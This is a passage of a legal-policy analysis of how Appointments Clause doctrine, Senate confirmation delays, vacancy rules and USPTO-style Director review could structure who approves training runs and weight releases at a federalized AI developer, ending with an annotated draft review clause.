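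Approvals would be harder to challenge. The best plaintiff would probably be a private AI company that lost customers to a free or subsidised government model. In *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970), the Supreme Court let companies that sold data-processing services challenge a ruling that allowed national banks to compete with them. An AI company could argue that a federal release had harmed it in the same way, even if its real complaint was about price rather than safety.

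People who feared that criminals would misuse a published model would have a weaker case. Their injury would be in the future and depend on what strangers chose to do, which courts often find too speculative. After an attack, the injury would have happened, but a court could not undo the release of the weights. The best time to sue would be between the announcement and the release, which might be only a few days apart.

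Individual senators would probably lack standing to challenge an invalid appointment, even though it bypassed their vote. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that members of Congress lacked standing to challenge a statute that they said reduced the effect of their votes. People who wanted the government to release a model it was withholding would usually lack standing too, unless a statute gave them a right to use the model.

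A decision to train a model for internal use might never reach a court. When the run starts, nobody outside the laboratory has lost anything, and if the project is secret, outsiders might not know about it. Federal law also generally limits suits against agencies to final actions with legal consequences, and an instruction to begin training may have none. If the laboratory's head of safety objected, the disagreement would be between two executive branch officials, who would normally have to take it to their superiors rather than to a court.

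A few outsiders might still have a claim, but they would not be well placed to stop a dangerous run. Neighbours of a new data centre could complain about noise or pollution, though they would have to connect that harm to the official who approved the training run. Authors whose books the laboratory had copied could show a more direct injury, but federal law generally limits copyright claims against the government to compensation.

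The appointment rule binds the government even if no one can sue. For internal training, though, the main enforcers would be the executive branch's own lawyers and Congress, which controls the laboratory's budget and can question its officials. A judge might not learn who approved a training run until years later, in a lawsuit over the finished model's release.

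## Giving the decision to a Senate-confirmed official

Congress could avoid most of these disputes by giving the final decision to an official whom the President has nominated and the Senate has confirmed. That process is valid for both principal and inferior officers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out. If a confirmed official approved a model, a court would have no reason to ask which kind of officer that official was.

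The Senate must have confirmed the official to a job that covers the decision, or to one that Congress can fairly extend to cover it. In *Shoemaker v. United States* (1893), the Supreme Court let Congress add duties to an existing office without a new appointment, noting that the new duties were germane to the old ones. The majority in *Weiss* took the same approach in holding that military officers needed no second appointment to serve as judges. A sitting Secretary of Energy, who already oversees national laboratories with some of the world's largest computers, could probably take on an AI laboratory without being confirmed again, though the argument would be weaker for a Secretary of Agriculture.

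### Four possible decision-makers

A cabinet secretary is the simplest choice, because only the President could overrule one. Lawyers disagree about whether a President may personally sign a decision that Congress has assigned to a secretary, but the President can tell the secretary what to decide and, as *Slaughter* confirms, dismiss one who refuses. A secretary who has read the test results can decide the same day, though a Secretary of Energy, who is also responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile, would find it harder to make time to read them. Under the department's founding statute, the Deputy Secretary, who is also Senate-confirmed, takes over if the Secretary leaves, so approvals can continue.

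An under secretary could work on AI full time. The secretary could overrule the under secretary unless Congress forbade it. Even then, the appointment would be valid because the under secretary would have been confirmed by the Senate, unlike the patent judges in *Arthrex*, whose decisions were also final. The President could also still dismiss the under secretary. A vacancy would cause less disruption than in the other arrangements, because the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which governs temporary replacements for confirmed officials, allows the head of an agency to perform the duties of a vacant lower office.

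The head of a new, freestanding AI agency would answer to the President alone and would have no other department to run. But the office might stay empty from the start. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in July 2011, Republican senators were refusing to confirm any director until Congress changed the bureau's structure. President Obama installed Richard Cordray through a recess appointment, which lets a President fill a post temporarily while the Senate is away, and the Senate did not confirm him until July 2013. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court held that three other recess appointments made the same day as Cordray's were invalid because the Senate's break had been too short. Senators who disliked a national AI laboratory could block its approvals by refusing to confirm the agency's head, without repealing any law.

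A board acting by majority vote would be the slowest of the four. Only the President could overrule it, by dismissing members and nominating others. The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 normally requires a board of Senate-confirmed members to announce its meetings a week ahead. The members can vote to shorten the notice, and they can close a meeting to protect secrets. In an emergency, a board could therefore act within a day or two, but only if enough members agreed.

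Vacancies can also easily disable a board. Many boards can act only with a quorum, a minimum number of members, and the Vacancies Act does not allow acting members on the board of an independent agency or a government corporation. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and thousands of appeals accumulated. A board that acts without a quorum risks having its decisions challenged. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that two members of the five-seat National Labor Relations Board could not use the board's powers, after the pair had decided almost 600 cases.

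The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, is perhaps the closest parallel to a federalized AI developer with a board. Its board needs five of its nine directors for a quorum, which it lost in 2025 after President Trump dismissed some of them. Seats are still changing hands, and the White House's *Nominations Sent to the Senate* (2026) includes a nominee for the remainder of a director's term. Power stations can keep running without a functioning board, and so would an AI developer's hosted models, including any that the board would have wanted to withdraw.

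Congress might still prefer a board because members of both parties could sit on it. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a supermajority, so that the President's party would need at least one vote from the other side. It warns that such rules might leave an agency unable to act quickly, "or at all". That risk might be acceptable for decisions to publish weights, but the same rule would be dangerous for decisions to withdraw a model, because a minority could keep a harmful model in service.

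### Confirmation since the 2025 rule change

Senate confirmation has become much slower over the past four decades. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found in *Ready, Set...Wait* (2025) that the average time from nomination to confirmation rose from 49 days in Ronald Reagan's first term to 161 in Trump's first term and 193 under Joe Biden. Biden's nominees spent about 121 days in committee and another 70 waiting for the full Senate, according to Federal News Network's *Amid growing delays, Partnership calls for reforms to Senate confirmation process* (2024).

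In September 2025 the Republican majority changed the second of those stages. Until then, the Senate had needed every senator's consent to consider nominees as a group, and Democrats were insisting on separate votes. Under the new procedure, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025), the Senate first debates a resolution listing the nominees it will take together, then debates the nominees and confirms them all in one vote. A simple majority can end debate at both steps, though each step involves a wait of two session days and up to 30 hours of further debate. The majority leader introduced the first resolution, with 48 names, on 8 September, and the Senate confirmed the group ten days later.

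The procedure excludes 21 of the highest posts, including the Secretaries of Energy and Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. An under secretary qualifies. The head of a new AI agency would probably qualify too, unless Congress put the job on the top level of the executive pay scale, which the Senate used to define the exclusion. Putting the job on that level to give it more prestige could therefore make it slower to fill.

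Grouping the nominees has saved the Senate much time without shortening the wait for most of them. *Fewer nominees, easier confirmations*, the Partnership for Public Service's analysis of Trump's first 400 days back in office, reports 253 recorded Senate votes on executive nominees before the change and 36 after it. Yet the average nominee had waited 157 days, the longest on record, compared with 78 at the same point in Trump's first term. Averages taken early in a term leave out everyone still waiting, which helps explain why 78 is so far below the 161-day average for that whole term. The rule change did not speed up committees, which examine nominees' records and hold hearings. A committee can also take no action on a nominee, which is more common than voting to reject one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Presidential Nominations*.

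A nominee can still be dropped from a group. Political Wire's *Republicans Brawl Over Trump’s Diplomatic Nominees* (2026) relays a Semafor report that any one Republican senator can object to a name in the package, and that the party left out three ambassadorial nominees in early December. Timing now matters even more than procedure because Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027. Before the election, Everett's *Democratic-controlled Senate would confirm ‘very few’ Trump nominees* (2026) reported the prediction in its title. A new AI post created by Congress in 2027 might stay empty until the next President took office, unless the two parties agreed on a nominee while negotiating the statute.

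### Empty offices and acting officials

About 1,340 federal posts require Senate confirmation, according to Brookings' *Will the new Senate rule make it easier for presidents to confirm*. In October 2026, more of them were vacant than at any time since Reagan's presidency, according to a Partnership for Public Service analysis published in the *Washington Post* and summarised in Raw Story's *Trump admin ‘running out of time’ to fill posts* (2026). The Partnership (2024) identified 83 posts that had been vacant for more than half of the period from 2009 to 2023. Under Biden, confirming someone to one of these 83 posts took 248 days on average.

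The Senate is only partly to blame for the vacancies. Partnership for Public Service's *Quiet Chaos* reports that by July 2026 Trump had made 578 nominations in his second term, the fewest by that point for any President since at least Reagan. Twenty-seven confirmed officials had also left the cabinet departments in 18 months, after an average of eight months in the job, and nearly a third of them had waited longer for confirmation than they served. At the end of May, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump slow-rolling Cabinet nominations ahead of midterm elections* (2026), there was no confirmed Attorney General or Secretary of Labor, and the Director of National Intelligence was about to leave.

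Acting officials fill many of the vacancies. The Vacancies Act generally lets them serve for 210 days, or 300 if the post is empty around the start of a new President's first term, and the limit is suspended while the Senate considers a first nominee (Partnership for Public Service, 2024). By default the first assistant to the vacant office takes over, but the President may choose a confirmed official from elsewhere in the government, or a senior employee of the same agency who has worked there for at least 90 days in the past year. The President could therefore put an unconfirmed employee in charge of releases for seven months. *Eaton*, the 1898 case about the vice-consul, suggests that this is lawful if the arrangement is truly temporary.

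When an acting official's time runs out, agencies can often delegate the vacant office's duties to someone, sometimes the same person, with no time limit. The Partnership for Public Service criticises this practice as an easy way around the Act. Congress can prevent it by providing that only the named official may approve a release. An approval by anyone else after the deadline would then have no legal force under the Act, except when the agency head is covering a vacant office below. Invalidating an approval would not help once the model's weights were public.

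A better statute would name Senate-confirmed substitutes in advance. For example, the decision could fall first to the under secretary, then to the Secretary of Energy, then to the Deputy Secretary. If all three offices were empty, nobody could approve a release. But whoever was on duty should be able to stop a training run or suspend a hosted model, and a confirmed official could lift the suspension later.

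Congress should also expect a President to use vacancies deliberately. If a secretary refused to publish a model's weights, the President could dismiss the secretary and have an acting replacement approve publication the same day. Lawyers disagree about whether the Vacancies Act applies after a dismissal, since it refers to an official who "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job. Congress could settle the question for AI by barring acting officials from approving the publication of weights.

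### Leaving the decision to the President

Congress could instead require the President to approve a release personally. The Appointments Clause would then matter much less, because the President is elected rather than appointed. Scientists, laboratory managers and even the Secretary of Energy would only advise him. The office is also never empty for long, since the Vice President takes over if the President dies or cannot serve.

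A panel's recommendation must not bind the President in practice. If the statute said that the President "shall approve" any model a panel had cleared, the panel would be making the decision, and its members would need Senate confirmation unless a confirmed official supervised them. A rule that a recommendation took effect unless the President objected within ten days would be nearly as doubtful. The President could stop the release, but the Supreme Court does not count the President as an inferior officer's superior. It would be safer to require the President's signature before a recommendation takes effect.

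The law on covert action offers wording to copy. Since 1991, the President has had to approve each covert operation in a written finding. In an emergency he may decide first, but someone must record the decision at once and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. A finding cannot authorise something that has already happened. For model weights, the last rule would matter most, because an aide could not publish them first and get a signature later.

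*Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) shows how courts treat a recommendation that the President is free to reject. The Secretary of Commerce had sent the President the results of the 1990 census, which the President used to calculate each state's seats in the House of Representatives. The Supreme Court held that the Secretary's report was not a final agency action, because the President could have told the Secretary to revise it. It also held that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. People challenging a release that the President approved therefore could not make the usual argument that an agency had acted unreasonably, but they could still claim a violation of the Constitution.

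A general statute lets Presidents delegate duties that Congress has given them, unless the law assigning the duty forbids it. They may delegate to the head of a department or agency, or to another official whose post requires Senate confirmation. Such a delegation would cause no constitutional difficulty, and the effect would be the same as if Congress had chosen a cabinet secretary directly. If Congress wanted the President's own judgement, it would have to prohibit delegation. It could reasonably do so only for rare decisions, such as publishing weights or giving them to an ally, because no President could rule on every capability threshold during a training run.

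### A White House adviser

A White House aide who has not been confirmed by the Senate, such as the national security adviser or an official in charge of AI policy, cannot lawfully make the final decision on a release. A President might prefer to leave the decision to a trusted aide, whom he or she can appoint in a day without Senate confirmation. The aide can gather the evidence, chair the meetings and recommend a decision.

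Under *Edmond*, an aide with standing power to approve models would be a principal officer, as would a laboratory chief who answers only to the President. Having the aide report to the President through an unconfirmed chief of staff would not change the aide's status, nor would an executive order or an act of Congress.

An adviser can have great influence without any formal power. An adviser might call the laboratory and tell the staff that the White House wants a model released that night. If the President made that decision and had the authority to make it, the adviser is only relaying it. If the Secretary of Energy hears the adviser's view, agrees and signs, the Secretary has made the decision. The problem arises if the staff obey the adviser when nobody with authority has made the decision.

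Judges have found it hard to tell whether someone is advising or deciding. In *Does 1–26 v. Musk* (2025), a trial judge in Maryland found that Elon Musk, then a senior adviser to the President, had probably violated the Appointments Clause by ordering the closure of the foreign aid agency's headquarters. Ten days later an appeals court suspended the judge's order because it thought the government was likely to show that Musk had acted as an adviser. A signed decision from a named official would have made the dispute much easier to resolve. The AI statute should forbid staff to start a release without a signed decision of this kind.

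Congress can also require Senate confirmation for a White House job. The Senate already confirms the National Cyber Director and the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both of whom work in the Executive Office of the President. A confirmed AI director there could make the final decisions, but the arrangement would lose the speed and privacy that made an adviser attractive.

### Whether confirmation is worth the delay

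Confirmation lets the public learn what an official thinks before they have any power. Senators could ask a nominee, under oath, how much risk of a cyberattack would justify withholding a model, or whether the nominee owned shares in a rival company. If a release later went wrong, voters would know whom to blame, as Hamilton intended.

The new Senate procedure weakens this argument somewhat, because a senator who votes for 48 people at once can plausibly claim not to have considered each one closely. But committees still examine nominees one at a time, and the Senate still votes separately on cabinet secretaries. The separate vote is a reason to give the most dangerous decisions to a secretary, or at least to let a secretary overrule the under secretary who makes them.

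Delay is the more serious objection, since five months is a long time in AI. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026. If a developer had to wait for the post to be filled, its models could be out of date before anyone could approve them. But the confirmation figures measure how long it takes to fill a post, not how long the official takes to decide. Naming a substitute to act during a vacancy removes most of the problem, which is why an under secretary in an existing department looks safer than the head of a new agency.

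Expertise is harder to provide, because few people understand frontier models well enough to judge them, and many of those work for the companies that build them. To become a nominee, such a person might have to sell shares, take a large pay cut and wait for months in a process that past nominees described to the Partnership for Public Service as "purgatory" and "a root canal". But the official who makes the final decision does not have to be a leading scientist. A capable administrator can read a test report, question the people who wrote it and ask for a second opinion, much as a Secretary of Defense does with a new weapon.

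Even a good appointee could have too much work to review each decision properly. Thomas Jefferson had this problem with patent applications as Secretary of State, and a busy secretary today might end up signing whatever the laboratory sent. Releases of model weights are rare enough for a confirmed official to study each one. But decisions during a training run may come at any hour, and the engineers watching the results will usually know more about them than any confirmed official.

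## Letting subordinates decide, subject to review

Congress could leave most decisions to an expert whom the Senate has not confirmed, provided that a confirmed official can review them. Suppose the Secretary of Energy appoints a release administrator, who decides whether to continue a training run or release a finished model. The administrator could act at any hour, and the Secretary would step in only when something looked wrong. In *Braidwood*, the Supreme Court treated it as normal in federal agencies for an expert to make the first decision independently and for a politically accountable superior to be able to change it. But the superior must have real power over the decision, which depends on how Congress words the statute.

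### Silence or a signature

A drafter must first decide what happens if the Secretary does nothing. Under section 557(b) of the Administrative Procedure Act (5 U.S.C. 557(b)), a hearing officer's initial decision becomes the agency's own unless a party appeals or the agency takes up the case itself within the time its rules allow. An agency that reviews the decision "has all the powers which it would have in making the initial decision".

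For vaccines, silence has the opposite effect. A federal advisory committee recommends which vaccines most health insurers must cover. Under a health department regulation, 45 CFR 147.130(a)(1)(ii), insurers must follow a recommendation only once the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has adopted it, so the director can block it by not acting.

Either rule would probably satisfy the Appointments Clause, because *Arthrex* requires only that the superior be able to review a decision, not that the superior review every one. If the Secretary overlooks a memo, treating silence as consent lets out a model that the Secretary might have stopped, while requiring a signature delays a harmless one. Silence as consent therefore suits frequent decisions that the Secretary can reverse later, such as letting a training run continue past a checkpoint. Requiring a signature is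 safer for publishing weights, which the Secretary cannot undo.

Congress would have to write either rule into the AI statute. Section 557(b) applies only where another statute requires an agency to decide on the record after a hearing, and nothing would require a hearing before a federal laboratory released its own model.

### Who reviews, and who may ask

The reviewer can rank below a cabinet secretary, as the Director of the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) ranks below the Secretary of Commerce. An under secretary for AI could therefore review decisions. An official without Senate confirmation can also be a reviewer, with a confirmed official above them. Until January 2025 the CDC director did not need Senate confirmation but answered to a health secretary who did.

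Section 557(b) allows review at a party's request or on the agency's own motion. At the USPTO, only the parties to a case may request review, which works because the losing side has good reason to do so. When a laboratory approves its own model, there is no losing side, so the statute should let particular officials request review, such as the head of safety testing or the Secretary of Defense.

Allowing parties to request review need not give them a right to be heard. USPTO's *Rules Governing Director Review of Patent Trial and Appeal Board Decisions* quotes *CyWee v. Google* (2023), in which the Federal Circuit reasoned that the Appointments Clause exists to keep unappointed officials from holding too much power and gives litigants no right to seek a rehearing from the Director.

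The Secretary should also be able to start a review without waiting for a request. *Edmond* suggests that this is not strictly necessary, since the military appeals court could not choose its own cases but had to hear any case that the Judge Advocate General sent. But a secretary who depended on someone else to refer cases would be in a weaker position, especially if the people who knew about a problem were the ones who had approved the release.

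### Technical findings and the record

The law allows a reviewer to defer somewhat to technical findings. In *Edmond*, the higher court decided legal questions afresh but accepted findings of fact that had some competent evidence behind them. The USPTO Director, by contrast, reviews everything afresh, including the facts.

*Universal Camera Corp. v. NLRB* (1951) offers a middle course. The Supreme Court held that a labour agency could reject its hearing examiner's findings, but that a court reviewing the agency's decision had to consider the examiner's report. Under a similar rule, a Secretary of Energy could reject testers' conclusion that a model would not help someone design a pathogen. But the conclusion would remain in the record for a reviewing court to consider, so the Secretary would need a good reason for rejecting it.

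The Secretary also needs to see the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock agents in Kansas City complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had cut their fees without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear," but allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence first. *Morgan* concerned a statute that required a full hearing, so it would not bind a laboratory releasing its own model, but its standard is still sensible. A Secretary could rely on a ten-page summary of the safety tests if the full results were available and the summary reported the failures.

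According to the USPTO's *Director Review process*, the Director receives the request for review, the judges' decision, the parties' arguments and evidence, and advice from board members. The Director normally decides on that record but can order more evidence or an oral hearing. For an AI model, the record should also include written objections from staff and a list of dangers that nobody tested for.

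### Reversing, sending back and refusing

After *Arthrex*, the USPTO Director can affirm, reverse, modify or cancel a ruling, or send it back to the board. The power to modify would be particularly useful for AI, because if the administrator approved publishing a model's weights, the Secretary could allow hosted access instead or limit the model to a few hundred customers.

A reviewer who could only send decisions back might get the same answer again, as happened in one case listed in USPTO's *Status of Director Review requests*. In November 2025 the Director, John Squires, cancelled a decision to open a trial of a tyre-sensor company's patent and returned the case to the board. In January 2026 he cancelled a second decision to open the trial and refused the trial himself.

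The Constitution probably does not require that much for approvals, since *Braidwood* requires only a power to block them. Sending an approval back would be enough, but only if the model stayed unreleased while the administrator reconsidered.

Review of refusals is also optional for the government's own models, though probably not for private companies' licence applications. Congress can therefore choose whether to let the Secretary overturn refusals for government models. If the Secretary has that power, one politician can release a model that every expert opposed, but otherwise an overcautious administrator could keep a useful model from the public.

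The USPTO Director can review refusals to open a trial as well as decisions to open one, and Directors have used this power differently. In August 2024 Director Kathi Vidal cancelled three refusals and sent the cases back to the board. Between March and June 2026 Squires completed seven reviews of decisions to open trials, some covering several related cases, and refused a trial in every one. An AI statute that made refusals reviewable could produce similar swings from one reviewing officer to the next.

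### The Patent Office since 2021

The USPTO set up its review process eight days after the *Arthrex* ruling. At first it changed very little. Managing IP's *What does USPTO director review really change?*, written before Vidal took over as director in April 2022, reports that the office had granted two of 77 requests, or 2.6%. The board had been granting about 10% of requests for an ordinary rehearing.

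Reviews on the Director's own motion soon outnumbered those that parties had requested, by 21 to 12 in Crowell & Moring's *Update on Director Review Grants of PTAB Decisions 2.5 Years After Arthrex*, which counts related cases as one. If the law had allowed review only on request, the Director might have missed many of the cases that seemed most important. The office made the process permanent in a regulation that took effect on 31 October 2024.

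During 2025 the office adjusted the procedure several times. It let the winning side answer a request for review, and later limited that answer to 15 pages and five business days. For requests that raise no important question of law or policy, the Director now consults at least three board members. A separate advisory committee has one member from each of five parts of the office and excludes the judges who decided the case and anyone who examined the patent. An AI laboratory could likewise keep the people who tested a model from advising the Secretary on whether their own tests were good enough.

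The Director may also hand a review to a panel. Panels finished nine such reviews between January 2025 and June 2026 and changed the board's decision in five of them.

The length of these reviews has varied widely. In May 2026 Squires opened and finished one in eight days. Another, involving TikTok, began in June 2025 and took nearly ten months. When the Director reviews a decision to open a trial, the trial usually continues during the review. That is tolerable for a patent, but an AI model that stayed on sale during a ten-month safety review could do a lot of damage.

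The largest change was in who makes the first decision on whether to open a trial. Earlier Directors had let the board choose which trials to open. In March 2025 the acting Director, Coke Morgan Stewart, began deciding personally whether to refuse trials on discretionary grounds, meaning reasons other than the strength of the challenge. Squires at first left these decisions to Stewart, who had become his deputy. Cook, Sloan and Johnson (2025) found that Stewart, with a patent judge filling in when she had a conflict of interest, had decided 526 cases by 9 October and refused 61% of them.

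On 17 October Squires took over all decisions on opening trials and gave his reasons in an open letter (USPTO, 2025). He had told senators under oath at his confirmation hearing that the office's figures seemed "skewed", partly because it was invalidating so many patents, and had promised to run the system as Congress intended. The share of requests that led to a trial fell from about 65% in October 2024 to about 37% by February 2026, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Stats Show IPR Institution Rate Has Plummeted by 43%* (2026). Most of that fall came before Squires arrived or has several causes, so it does not measure the effect of his decision alone.

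Whatever the policy's merits, this is roughly the accountability the Appointments Clause is meant to produce. The Senate confirmed a nominee who had told it his views, and he then acted on those views under his own name. He has explained his decisions less fully. Most of his decisions on opening trials come as a "summary notice", according to Morrison Foerster's *The Director Decides*.

Squires also removed a safeguard when he took over the first decision on whether to open a trial. A party who now asks for Director review of a decision to open one is asking him to reconsider his own decision. A Secretary of Energy who was unhappy with the release administrator might be tempted to do the administrator's job too. That would be constitutional, but nobody would then check the Secretary's first decision.

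In June 2026 the office changed the timetable again, giving parties 30 days instead of 14 to ask the Director to review a decision to open a trial, with extensions in exceptional circumstances. Squires made the change in a case involving three trials dating from December 2025. National Law Review's *USPTO Director Defines “Exceptional Circumstances” for Director Review* (2026) explains that the board had refused to end the trials because it thought it lacked authority to do so on discretionary grounds. Squires then reviewed the cases on his own motion, which the article calls a rare step, and ended all three.

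### Delegating the power to review

Arthrex, the company that won the 2021 case, never got a decision from a Senate-confirmed official. When it asked for the rehearing the Supreme Court had made possible, the USPTO had neither a Director nor a Deputy Director. Under a standing order from 2016, the Director's work passed to the Commissioner for Patents, Drew Hirshfeld, whom the Secretary of Commerce had appointed without Senate confirmation. Hirshfeld refused a rehearing in October 2021 and declared the patent judges' ruling the agency's final decision.

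Arthrex went back to court and lost. The Federal Circuit's *Arthrex, Inc. v. Smith & Nephew, Inc.* (2022) held that an inferior officer may temporarily do the work of an absent confirmed official. It relied on *Eaton*, in which a sick consul general had put a missionary in charge of the American consulate in Siam. The missionary served for 309 days. Hirshfeld had been standing in for 268 days when he ruled on Arthrex's request, and his role was to end when a new Director or Deputy Director arrived.

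The company also argued that Hirshfeld's decision was void under the Vacancies Act, because nobody had made him acting Director. The court answered that the Act restricts only duties that a statute or regulation reserves to one particular official. The patent statute lets the Director delegate powers, and nothing in it reserved rehearing requests to the Director. The government went further and told the court that none of the Director's duties were reserved in this way. The judges called the government's narrow view of the Act "disquieting" but thought the text was clear. A broader reading would have cast doubt on more than 668,000 patents that stand-ins had signed over the previous decade.

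Finally, Arthrex argued that the President could not freely dismiss Hirshfeld, since a Commissioner can be removed only for cause. The Federal Circuit replied that the President could end Hirshfeld's work as a stand-in at any time by naming an acting Director. The court followed this ruling in another patent owner's case later that year.

The decision makes sense for an office that handles thousands of cases, but its result is uncomfortable. The Supreme Court had required that a confirmed official be able to overrule the patent judges, yet for nearly ten months after that ruling, the person with that power was unconfirmed and, as Commissioner, was a member of their board. The decision also depended on the vacancy being temporary and did not settle whether a stand-in could hold the power indefinitely.

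A conflict of interest can have a similar effect even when the office is filled. In July 2025, apparently because Stewart had a conflict, patent judge Michelle Ankenbrand twice used the Director's review power to cancel other judges' decisions to open trials. People who understand frontier AI will often have worked for AI companies, so a federalized developer should expect conflicts too. Unless the statute named a confirmed substitute, the Secretary's power might pass to one of the administrator's colleagues, or even to the administrator.

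A delegation is easier to defend when the Secretary who made it remains in office, because the Secretary can take the power back, as Squires did. In *Braidwood*, Justice Kavanaugh suggested a regulation under which the health secretary "or his designee" would approve each recommendation, but he did not discuss whether the designee would need Senate confirmation.

### Signing first and ratifying later

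Officials can delegate a power more than once before anyone uses it. Congress authorised the Secretary of Health and Human Services to decide which products count as tobacco products. The Secretary delegated rule-making to the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who delegated it to the Associate Commissioner for Policy. In May 2016 Leslie Kux, who held that post, issued a rule that brought e-cigarettes under federal tobacco regulation. Kux was a career civil servant, according to Vaping360's *Deeming Rule Challenge Rejected by Federal Appeals Court*.

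E-cigarette businesses sued in 2018, arguing that Kux had never been appointed as an officer of any kind and that the rule was therefore void. In April 2019, during the lawsuit, FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb signed a statement adopting the rule as of its original date. He wrote that he had reviewed the rule carefully and had been closely involved in the policy.

In *Moose Jooce v. Food & Drug Administration* (2020), the D.C. Circuit held that this ratification, meaning a later approval by someone with the authority to act, had cured any defect, so it did not decide whether Kux could lawfully sign the rule. The court found no sign that Gottlieb had failed to evaluate the rule independently, and it refused to presume that a faulty appointment had harmed the businesses. It did not rely on an earlier ratification in which another Commissioner had approved the agency's past actions in general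 terms. A Secretary of Energy who wanted to rely on *Moose Jooce* should therefore ratify particular decisions after studying them. A blanket ratification each year of everything the laboratory had done would be much riskier.

The businesses had objected that Gottlieb ignored nearly three years of new evidence about the benefits of vaping. The court answered that he did not have to consider evidence that emerged after the record closed in 2016. It distinguished *Butte County v. Hogen* (2010), in which an agency had ignored a report that arrived while the matter was still before the Secretary of the Interior.

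This part of the ruling would work badly for AI. The most useful evidence about a model often appears after its release, when thousands of people have tried to misuse it. If the administrator lacked authority to release a hosted model and the Secretary ratified the release a year later, the Secretary might be able to disregard everything that had happened in the meantime. Congress could require an up-to-date safety assessment before any ratification. For published weights, ratification might save the government from losing a lawsuit, but it would come too late for the Secretary to stop the release.

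### How review can fail

If the statute said that the administrator's decision "shall be final", a judge might take this to mean that the Secretary may not reverse it, which could bring back the problem in *Arthrex*. Another judge might think Congress was only specifying when a company could challenge the decision in court. If Congress means only to set the time for going to court, it should say so. At the USPTO, a timely request for Director review restarts the deadline for an appeal, so the parties know to wait for the Director's answer before suing.

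Review can also fail if the Secretary has to accept the experts' technical findings. If the law required the Secretary to approve any model that the testers rated below a danger threshold, the testers would be making the decision, as the patent judges did before *Arthrex*. No court has said how much deference is too much, and even the milder deference in *Edmond* could leave a Secretary with little to decide, since a dispute over an AI release may be almost entirely about what the tests mean.

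The third danger is that the Secretary will pressure testers instead of using the power to overrule them. A phone call asking a tester to reconsider a risk score can achieve the same result as a reversal without producing an order that anyone can criticise. The USPTO has tried to prevent this since *Arthrex*. A 2024 regulation bars the Director from discussing a coming decision with the judges on a panel, unless the Director is also on the panel. If the Director sends a case back, the board must decide it "independently and without direction from the Director".

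These limits do not weaken the Director's constitutional position, because the Coast Guard judges in *Edmond* were similarly protected from pressure and were still inferior officers.

### A draft clause

A statute could state the review power in six short paragraphs. In them, "Administrator" means the release administrator, and "this Act" means the law that sets up the federalized developer.

> 1. The Secretary may review any decision of the Administrator under this Act, including a refusal or a failure to decide, on request or on the Secretary's own initiative.
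> 2. The Administrator shall give the Secretary the complete record, including dissenting views. The Secretary shall consider the technical findings but is not bound by them.
> 3. The Secretary may affirm, modify, reverse or set aside the decision, or return it to the Administrator, and may suspend a training run or a release at any time.
> 4. No release may begin before the waiting period ends or while a review is pending. The period pauses while nobody is eligible to exercise the Secretary's power.
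> 5. The Secretary shall act by a signed order that gives reasons. Nobody else in the Department may direct the Administrator's decision in a particular case, and the Secretary may do so only by such an order.
> 6. Only someone serving in an office to which the President appointed them with the Senate's consent may exercise this power, whether as Secretary, acting Secretary or delegate. An order by anyone else has no effect, and nobody may ratify it.

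In paragraph 1, "may review" lets the Secretary choose whether to review a decision, as *Arthrex* allows. "Any decision" covers training and internal use as well as release. Including "a refusal" is a policy choice, and Congress could delete it for the government's own models if it wanted both officials to agree before a release. Congress should keep "a failure to decide", because otherwise an administrator could avoid review by never answering a request to withdraw a harmful model. "On request" deliberately gives nobody a right to a review. A separate list would specify who may ask for one.

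Paragraph 2 requires "the complete record", so the Administrator cannot send only the favourable tests. The phrase "including dissenting views" matters most inside a laboratory, where no opposing party will point out what is missing. The Secretary must "consider" the findings and so cannot simply ignore the scientists, but is "not bound", so the decision stays with the Secretary.

The verbs in paragraph 3 resemble those Congress chose in 2020 for the USPTO's trademark board, whose decisions the Director may "reconsider, and modify or set aside". "Reverse" makes clear that the Secretary can substitute a different decision. "Return it" lets the Secretary ask for better tests when the first ones were inadequate. "Suspend" covers models already in use, since the Secretary may need to cut off access before there is time for a full review. "At any time" means that the Secretary keeps the power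 after the waiting period ends.

Paragraph 4 leaves the length of the waiting period to another part of the statute. If the Secretary opens a review, the release waits for the result, unlike in a patent trial. The paragraph's second sentence covers vacancies. Without it, the waiting period could expire while there was no confirmed official to object, and a model would be released that nobody could lawfully have stopped.

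The "signed order" in paragraph 5 puts the Secretary's name on the decision, and "gives reasons" rules out the bare notices now common at the USPTO. The ban on direction "in a particular case" still lets the Secretary issue general safety standards. The ban covers people in the Department but does not mention the President, because after *Slaughter* a court might well strike down a provision that stops the President from instructing an executive official.

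Paragraph 6 prevents a repeat of what happened to Arthrex. It would allow a deputy or under secretary to conduct reviews, as well as a confirmed official from another department who was serving as acting Secretary. It would bar a career stand-in from conducting them, and it would bar an Administrator whom the Senate had not confirmed from reviewing his or her own decisions.

The clause needs the penalty in its last sentence because the Vacancies Act might not apply. The Act makes some unauthorised actions void and forbids anyone to ratify them, but under the Federal Circuit's ruling, that penalty covers only duties that one official alone may perform. Because paragraph 6 lets several confirmed officials exercise the power, the government could argue from *Moose Jooce* that a later signature had cured the problem. The drawback of the clause's penalty is that if an ineligible official suspended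 a model, the suspension would also be void, and a confirmed official would have to issue a new one.

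## Review before a release that cannot be undone

The draft clause bars a release until a waiting period ends, but it leaves the length of that period open. The timing of a review matters little for a patent, because the Director can save it months after the judges rule against it. But the publication of a model's weights cannot be undone, so it is too late for the Secretary of Energy to first review them after that.

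### Supervision after the event

In *Arthrex*, the Supreme Court objected that the Director could reassign a judge after a bad ruling but had "no means of countermanding the final decision already on the books". It then let the Director review rulings the judges had already made, so review can come after a decision and still count as supervision.

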